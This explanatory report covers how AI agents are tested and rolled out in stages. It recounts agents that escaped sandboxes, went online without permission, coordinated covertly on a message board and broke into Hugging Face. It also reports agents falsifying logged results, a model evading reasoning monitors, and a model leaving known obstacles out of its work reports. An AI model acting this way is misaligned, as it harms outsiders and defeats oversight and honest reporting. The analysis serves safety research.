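A much larger failure in July began while OpenAI was testing the abilities of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company ran the tests without the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to see the most the models could do. Agents got out of their isolated environments, attacked OpenAI's research systems and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

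The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
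| 4 July | Agents' activity brings down a shared internal service, and OpenAI's repairs over the next few days also clear the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

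OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, assigned each other tasks and sometimes sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the group.

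Joining the board greatly affected what an agent did next. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was outside their task. Others read the board and refused to participate. One agent paused because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a "go" message with a six-minute deadline. A tester who had run that agent alone might have seen it notice the problem and stop.

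Task difficulty also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. An agent that had no solvable task and no acceptable way to give up had plenty of time to look for other options.

Much of the attack was based on a misunderstanding. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but from reading about ExploitGym they believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A false belief about the test also changed what agents did in the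 safety test where they wrongly suspected prompt injection.

These 700 agents can't count as 700 independent failures. Suppose 20,000 agents run side by side, each has a one-in-20,000 chance of starting a message board, and many agents that find a board join in. There is a 63% chance that at least one board appears, possibly followed by hundreds of failures; otherwise, nothing happens. Testing 200 agents at a time would produce a board in only 1% of tests. The number of agents running together is therefore a test condition, like the length of the run.

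OpenAI later found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they used ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. If the chance of starting a board fell by the same factor, the risk for 20,000 agents would drop to about 1%, but it would return to 63% with two million agents. The hundredfold difference is good evidence that the test conditions made the behaviour much more common, but it doesn't show that ordinary use is safe at every scale.

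In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus calls the incident "kind of an upper bound" because OpenAI had disabled safeguards that might have prevented it, but he expects those safeguards to be imperfect and similar incidents to follow. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may have been unusual, but parts of it had appeared several times. During training in May, agents had already communicated without permission and reached the internet.

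The test also affected people who had no part in it. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate consequences were limited, but Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before knowing its source. The large budgets, hard tasks and loose restrictions that help testers measure an agent's capabilities also make a test more dangerous if its isolation fails.

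### How people supervise agents at work

A developer can also learn from sessions in which nothing goes badly wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents in Claude Code and through the company's public interface for other developers. For Claude Code, the study measured the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

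The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have learned to trust the agent with more ambitious work, and the product was also improving. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly and people were returning to work from the holidays.

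By these figures, a test set built from 10,000 randomly sampled January turns would include only about ten that lasted longer than 45 minutes. Testers interested in long runs have to oversample them and then correct for this when they estimate overall failure rates.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience.

| Measure in Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
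|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without approval for each step | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Experienced users more often let the agent work without checking every step, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that users catch the mistakes that matter. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it would have stopped using it.

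If users do supervise less closely over time, test results from close supervision go out of date, as in the earlier example of developers who came to trust the agent and caught fewer bad edits. Habits may form quickly, since users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

Agents also affect how much supervision they get. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic notes that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Testing with a simulated user who always answers immediately and correctly would overstate how well asking for clarification works.

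Anthropic could examine a wider range of uses through the public interface, but only one tool call at a time. Of about a million sampled calls, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

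A rate of 0.8% per call is less reassuring for long runs. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a run of 500 calls a 98% chance. In practice, these actions are probably spread unevenly, and many agents may never take one. Anthropic can't calculate the actual share of runs that include one, because it can't reliably link separate calls into runs. It also can't always distinguish real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest calls it found seem to have come from security evaluations.

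Claude classified all of these interactions, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking its classifications against the underlying records. Nearly half of the calls through the public interface, and most of the work in Claude Code, involved software engineering, where users can often run the result to see whether it works. People who use agents for legal or medical work may find mistakes harder to spot and may supervise the agents differently. Tests before release couldn't have measured these habits, because users develop them while working with the agent.

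### What a discovered failure proves

One confirmed failure proves that a developer's tests missed something, but it shows very little about how often such failures happen. If one serious incident occurs over some period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in another equally busy period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. That interval is valid only if the observer chose the period in advance. When people start counting because something has gone wrong, a single incident will tend to make the risk look higher than it is.

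The number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look, so it can rise even if agents behave no worse. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal in June 2026 while researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI found out nearly eight weeks later, when it reviewed its models' past activity. It has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and its review will take several months. On its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still describes the July attack as the most severe case it has found.

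Detection in hindsight is also easier than detection at the time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But for its investigation, the company had improved the monitor to better recognise that kind of behaviour. A new failure on 20 September was a harder test. According to Mediafax, the monitor detected an agent reaching an outside service after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the agent first reached the service. In other cases, staff had assumed that because an agent hadn't found the information it was looking for, it hadn't got out.

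Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models failed, and they decide what to publish. Outside investigators reduce this problem but don't remove it. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with METR. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The three investigators spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more text than they could read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and warned that the agents were often unreliable. They also couldn't run the main model involved.

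METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It states that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred.

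Records of an agent's actions may be wrong. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had falsified the displayed results of some actions, mostly in small trials. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records or different kinds of tampering. In either case, investigators need at least one record that the agent can't alter.

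It is also hard to know whether longer testing would have caught these failures. The speedrun model took an hour to escape its sandbox, so a half-hour test would have missed the escape. In the ExploitGym runs, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. This suggests longer tests reveal more, but agents that worked longer also had more time to find a board that others had already built.

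After a failure, developers could check whether their tests had been too short or had left out the situation in which the model failed. They could rerun the original tests on the version that misbehaved with ten times the time limit, and separately run tests of the original length that include that situation. If only the longer runs revealed the failure, the original tests had been too short, but if only the tests with the new situation did, more time would not have helped. OpenAI's July post describes new tests and a safer model, but not this comparison.

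## What staged deployment can and cannot establish

Staged deployment means giving a new agent to a few people, watching what it does, and letting more people use it only if the results are good enough. The developer can observe real use instead of imitating it, while few people are exposed to failures, but any harm the agent does during these stages is real.

### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to sell the invoice agent to 10,000 online shops.

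1. It sets out its evidence that the agent is ready for a first group, such as clean test runs, audits and working backups.
2. It gives the agent to 20 shops, without permission to email their customers.
3. It monitors the runs and asks the shops to report mistakes.
4. It stops the trial if certain failures occur. It has decided in advance which failures these are and who has the authority to stop.
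5. It turns each failure into a new test, corrects the agent, and runs all the old and new tests on the corrected version.
6. If the results meet the standard it set beforehand, it admits 200 shops and returns to step 3.

A developer who counts clean sessions from before step 5 towards the corrected agent's record is assuming that the correction changed nothing else.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, models train and work in sandboxes without live internet access, while teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work. In the external stage, people and organisations outside the company get access. At first, when OpenAI is least certain how the model behaves, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring.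 As access widens, it relies more on the model's training and system-level controls. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's 2025 policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. Company leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

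When a model moves from research to internal use, employees can give it access to much more of the internet, the company's Slack, its code and its infrastructure, as IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports. Isolating the model during research makes that stage safer but limits what the developer can learn. If the model has never had live internet access, for example, the developer has no record of how it behaves online.

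### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it had found in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026).

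Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. In tests, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking for permission. The trade-off is especially difficult for long tasks, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't do a week's work, but persistence also led OpenAI's long-running model to get out of its sandbox in the July case.

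OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. In safety documentation quoted by thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be much better than the cancelled one, since the published comparison is with an older model. But Jain described the standard for release only as "extremely high", so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

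The cancellation shows that OpenAI is sometimes willing to hold back a finished model. It provides no evidence about whether the company would act as firmly if a model failed after release to its first customers, when withdrawing it would disrupt their work.

### How Anthropic holds models back

Anthropic also reviews models before its employees can use them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The report rates catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it examines as less likely in external use than in internal use, whereas most discussion of staged deployment assumes that the danger grows as more people get access.

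In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The new version relies on reports about the company's overall risk every three to six months, and it lets senior officers, the board and a supervisory trust veto major advances in capability. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan of action with few real commitments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. Whether it stopped would then depend on other companies' releases as well as on evidence about the model.

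On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had nevertheless paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use it for research on future models for 14 days. The company wants this wait to slow AI's role in improving itself, but it could also serve as an early stage for observing the model on other work. That is enough time to run a week-long task twice in a row.

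### How far a clean stage carries

Suppose an early stage of 1,000 sessions passes without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Up to 30 of the next 10,000 sessions could then be expected to fail. If none fail, the bound drops to about 0.03%, but another tenfold expansion could again bring 30 failures. If the next stage has *k* times as many sessions as have run so far without a failure, the bound allows for up to 3*k* expected failures, however many sessions have already run.

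Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who study the reliability of software, developed a more optimistic argument for self-driving cars. They call it "bootstrapping" confidence, because each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat longer one. A simple version of the calculation starts with the developer's confidence *c*, before the first stage, that the agent never fails in the way that matters. If it can fail, it does so at some unknown rate *p* per session. After *n* clean sessions, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

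*P*(clean) = [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Since the developer doesn't know the failure rate *p*, it uses the value that gives the worst result. Suppose it starts with 50% confidence that the agent never fails, has seen 1,000 clean sessions and plans 10,000 more. The worst value is then about 0.03%. An agent with that failure rate would have a 75% chance of completing the first 1,000 sessions without a failure, but would probably fail about three times in the next 10,000. Even with this worst-case value, the developer can put the chance of a clean second stage at 60%, because the agent may be one that never fails.

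| Size of the next stage, compared with all clean sessions so far | Failures the 95% bound allows | Chance of a clean stage, from 50% initial confidence | Chance of a clean stage, from 90% initial confidence | Stages needed to go from 1,000 to a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | at least 83% | at least 97% | 10 |
| Twice as large | 6 | at least 75% | at least 96% | 7 |
| Ten times as large | 30 | at least 60% | at least 93% | 3 |

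Smaller steps are safer but take longer. The 90% column also shows that good evidence before the first stage can help more than caution later. A developer with 90% initial confidence can expand tenfold and still have a better chance of a clean stage than one with 50% confidence that only repeats what it has already done. With no initial confidence, the formula gives no guarantee, so observing early users adds to the evidence from testing but can't replace it.

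The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that neither the agent nor its use changes. It also requires a reason to believe that the agent never fails, which is hard to find for a system that acts partly at random. In practice, *c* would have to be the developer's confidence that the failure rate is too low to matter over the planned number of sessions.

### What a stopping rule can limit

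A developer can limit harm without knowing the failure rate by stopping at the first failure it notices. If it notices each harmful run with probability *d*, the expected number of harmful runs by the time it stops is 1/*d*, counting the one it notices. That is two if it notices half of them and ten if it notices a tenth. If it notices only a tenth, about one trial in twenty will have 29 or more harmful runs. An agent that fails more often reaches its first noticed failure sooner, but the expected number of harmful runs by then is the same.

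As in testing, a clean record is weaker evidence when the developer misses failures. If the developer notices one failure in ten and has seen none in 1,000 sessions, the next 10,000 sessions could include 300 failures, of which it would notice about 30.

In reality, the developer may also take time to notice the failure and stop the agent. If users start *r* sessions a day and *L* days pass between the harm and the stop, the expected total is about

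1/*d* + *p* × *r* × *L*.

If 0.3% of sessions fail, a developer runs 1,000 sessions a day, and each failure has a 50% chance of being noticed, a one-day delay results in a total of 5 harmful runs. An eight-week delay, about as long as OpenAI took to discover its agent's access to the Australian health portal, results in 170. The developer can reduce that number by admitting fewer users or reacting faster.

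OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. IThome reports that the company has also built a "control room" that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This does not shorten the time people take to decide to give that order. In the September incident, the run continued for more than two hours after a person had begun reviewing the alert.

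Estimates of *d* for real monitoring systems are harder to find. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, reports that about half of the text that agents at Anthropic process passed through the main monitor at some point. After filtering out false alarms, the system passes about 50 runs a week to human reviewers. If harm is spread evenly, a perfect monitor that covers half of the text will miss about half of the harm. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

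Developers also cannot assume that *d* stays the same from one model to the next. thezvi reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. If a stage has fewer alerts than the one before, the new model may be safer or harder to monitor. To tell which, developers have to measure detection again for each model, for instance by planting known failures.

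### Waiting for results from long tasks

An agent that does five-minute tasks can produce almost 300 results a day, while an agent that does week-long tasks produces one a week. Ten agents doing week-long tasks would need nearly two years to complete 1,000 runs. A thousand agents could complete them in a week, but the developer would have to start every run before seeing how any of them ended. If failures become visible only at the end and 1% of runs are harmful, about ten runs will have caused harm before the developer can respond.

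Running 50 agents at a time is a compromise, but it takes 20 weeks, and by then the model may be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, enough time for 50 agents to complete 550 week-long runs. If all of those runs were clean, the bound would be about 0.5% by the time the developer replaced the model.

Monitoring unfinished runs lets developers detect visible harm sooner, but other harm stays hidden after the run ends. A shop may not learn that the invoice agent broke its tax export until the tax office rejects a file months later. Suppose such failures occur evenly throughout a 30-day trial and take 60 days on average to discover, with the same chance of discovery each day. If the developer reviews the trial when it ends, only about a fifth of the failures that will eventually surface will have done so.

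Developers' own records show that a month that seemed free of incidents can turn out to have had some. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. It also reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. These incidents happened in tests, not trials with customers, but records of trials can have the same gaps.

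### Keeping early harm small

Admitting only 20 shops limits how many customers can lose money, but it doesn't limit how much damage one agent can do. An agent with internet access and a valid password can harm people who have nothing to do with the shops. The size of a stage therefore depends on the agents' permissions as well as the number of users.

A developer can keep harm small by withholding permissions, as the company in the example does with email. But the company cannot tell from 1,000 clean sessions without email whether the agent will send false invoices once it can. The company would do better to change one thing at a time. It could first allow email in the same 20 shops, with a delay during which staff can cancel each message, then remove the delay, and then add more shops. If failures appear, it will know which change to investigate. However, each change adds a stage, and with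 week-long tasks each stage takes at least a week.

Delays and backups also help with harm that stopping the agent wouldn't undo, but they work less well if the damage looks like normal output. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, again quoted by thezvi, describes how a model could corrupt the company's research by altering evaluation results or giving misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might cause no immediate harm and pass human review, but its effects would carry over to later models, and withdrawing the original model wouldn't repair them.

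### Early users and later ones

The bound from an early stage applies to later users only if they give the agent similar work. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers, then to other paying users, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Security experts may be good at spotting dangerous behaviour, but they give an agent different tasks than an accountant or a travel agent would.

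Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of sessions with software engineers and in 1% of sessions with everyone else. If engineers make up 95% of early users, the early failure rate is 0.145%. If they make up only 30% of later users, the rate rises to 0.73%, about five times as high, although the agent hasn't changed. The developer can correct for a different mix of users if it knows the failure rate in each group. But 1,000 early sessions would include only about 50 with people who aren't engineers, and even if none of those sessions failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on that group's failure rate would still be about 6%.

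Employees are an even more unusual group. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that many of the company's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, as their default for technical and non-technical tasks, which broadens the evidence beyond coding. But they know the model's weaknesses better than most customers do and can ask the people who built it for help.

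Safeguards also have to stay the same from one stage to the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations without the filters that protect its public products from May 2025 to April 2026. That gap concerned misuse, not agents acting on their own, but it lasted eleven months at a company that pays close attention to its safeguards. Before counting sessions from different settings as one clean record, a developer should check which protections were running in each.

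### Internal use and people outside the company

In 2025, METR and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research each argued that models can be dangerous before their developers release them. Employees already use a model for real work, often with more access and fewer restrictions than customers will have. On this view, internal use is a form of deployment and needs its own evidence of safety.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that both incidents OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved models the public couldn't use. In that article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the attack on Hugging Face to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. Unlike OpenAI's employees, Hugging Face hadn't chosen to work with the models.

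Developers have partly accepted the first argument. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models that reached "Critical", its highest capability level, but the company now reviews every model before internal use. This improves the evidence for the internal stage, but whichever stage comes first, the developer still enters it knowing only how the model behaves in tests.

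Staged deployment exposes far fewer outsiders to harm than releasing a model to everyone at once. But compared with not running the model at all, even a small stage imposes a risk on people who have no say in it and may get nothing in return. How much risk is acceptable is partly a political question, which a developer can't settle by collecting more sessions. The developer can reduce the risk by cutting off internet access, as OpenAI now does in research, but employees' work often requires that access.

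### Commercial pressure

Stopping a trial costs money and lets competitors move ahead, so a company may be tempted to explain away the evidence for stopping. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has slowed some development.

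Such pressure lowers the chance of a stop in the earlier formula. If monitors catch half of all harmful runs but managers dismiss four out of five alerts as unimportant, the chance that a harmful run stops the trial falls from 50% to 10%. The expected number of harmful runs by the time the trial stops rises from two to ten, as it would if monitors caught only one harmful run in ten. Some dismissals are honest mistakes. OpenAI's decision in June to let the ExploitGym evaluation continue after an alert may have been one. Deciding in advance which events require a stop leaves less room for both honest mistakes and dismissals made under pressure.

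Recent decisions to hold back models are evidence on the other side. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while competing with Anthropic for business customers. Anthropic paused its releases less than two weeks after going public, and Amodei acknowledged "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies can also compete on safety, because recruits and customers reward good practices and other firms then copy them. But he accepts that commercial competition can push standards down and calls for legislation to govern the pace of development. The companies also chose to publicise these decisions, and outsiders have no comparable list of cases in which a company went ahead after somebody recommended stopping.

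### Outside assessors

People who don't work for the developer could compile such a list. In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
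| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a broader study of monitoring is under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

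Some of this work addresses gaps that matter for long-horizon agents. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which could help estimate *d*. Transluce will examine how much the alignment tests cover. But as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission for staged deployment, because clean stages mean little if nobody outside the company knows whether it applied its stopping rule.

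The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that talking to employees is how outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

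Apollo has secured some protection for its independence. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

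*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. It also recommends that audits cover internal deployment and how companies make safety decisions, and it proposes four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

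### Duties after release

Laws now require some of what developers used to do voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments.

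The European code asks developers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them after release. California's act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes eight weeks to find out what its agent did can meet the deadline and still report the incident more than two months after it happened. Prompt reporting therefore depends on good monitoring. Many failures that matter for staged deployment, such as an agent tampering with a test or misusing a colleague's password, may also be too minor to count as critical incidents, even though they could be early signs of something worse.

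Some officials want to intervene earlier. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports. California has sued the company over what the state calls 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and risk assessments that also cover models used only inside a company. Such rules could make it harder for a developer to ignore its own standards under commercial pressure, but regulators would still face the same statistical limits. If they required 3,000 clean week-long runs before each release, 50 agents would need more than a year to complete them.
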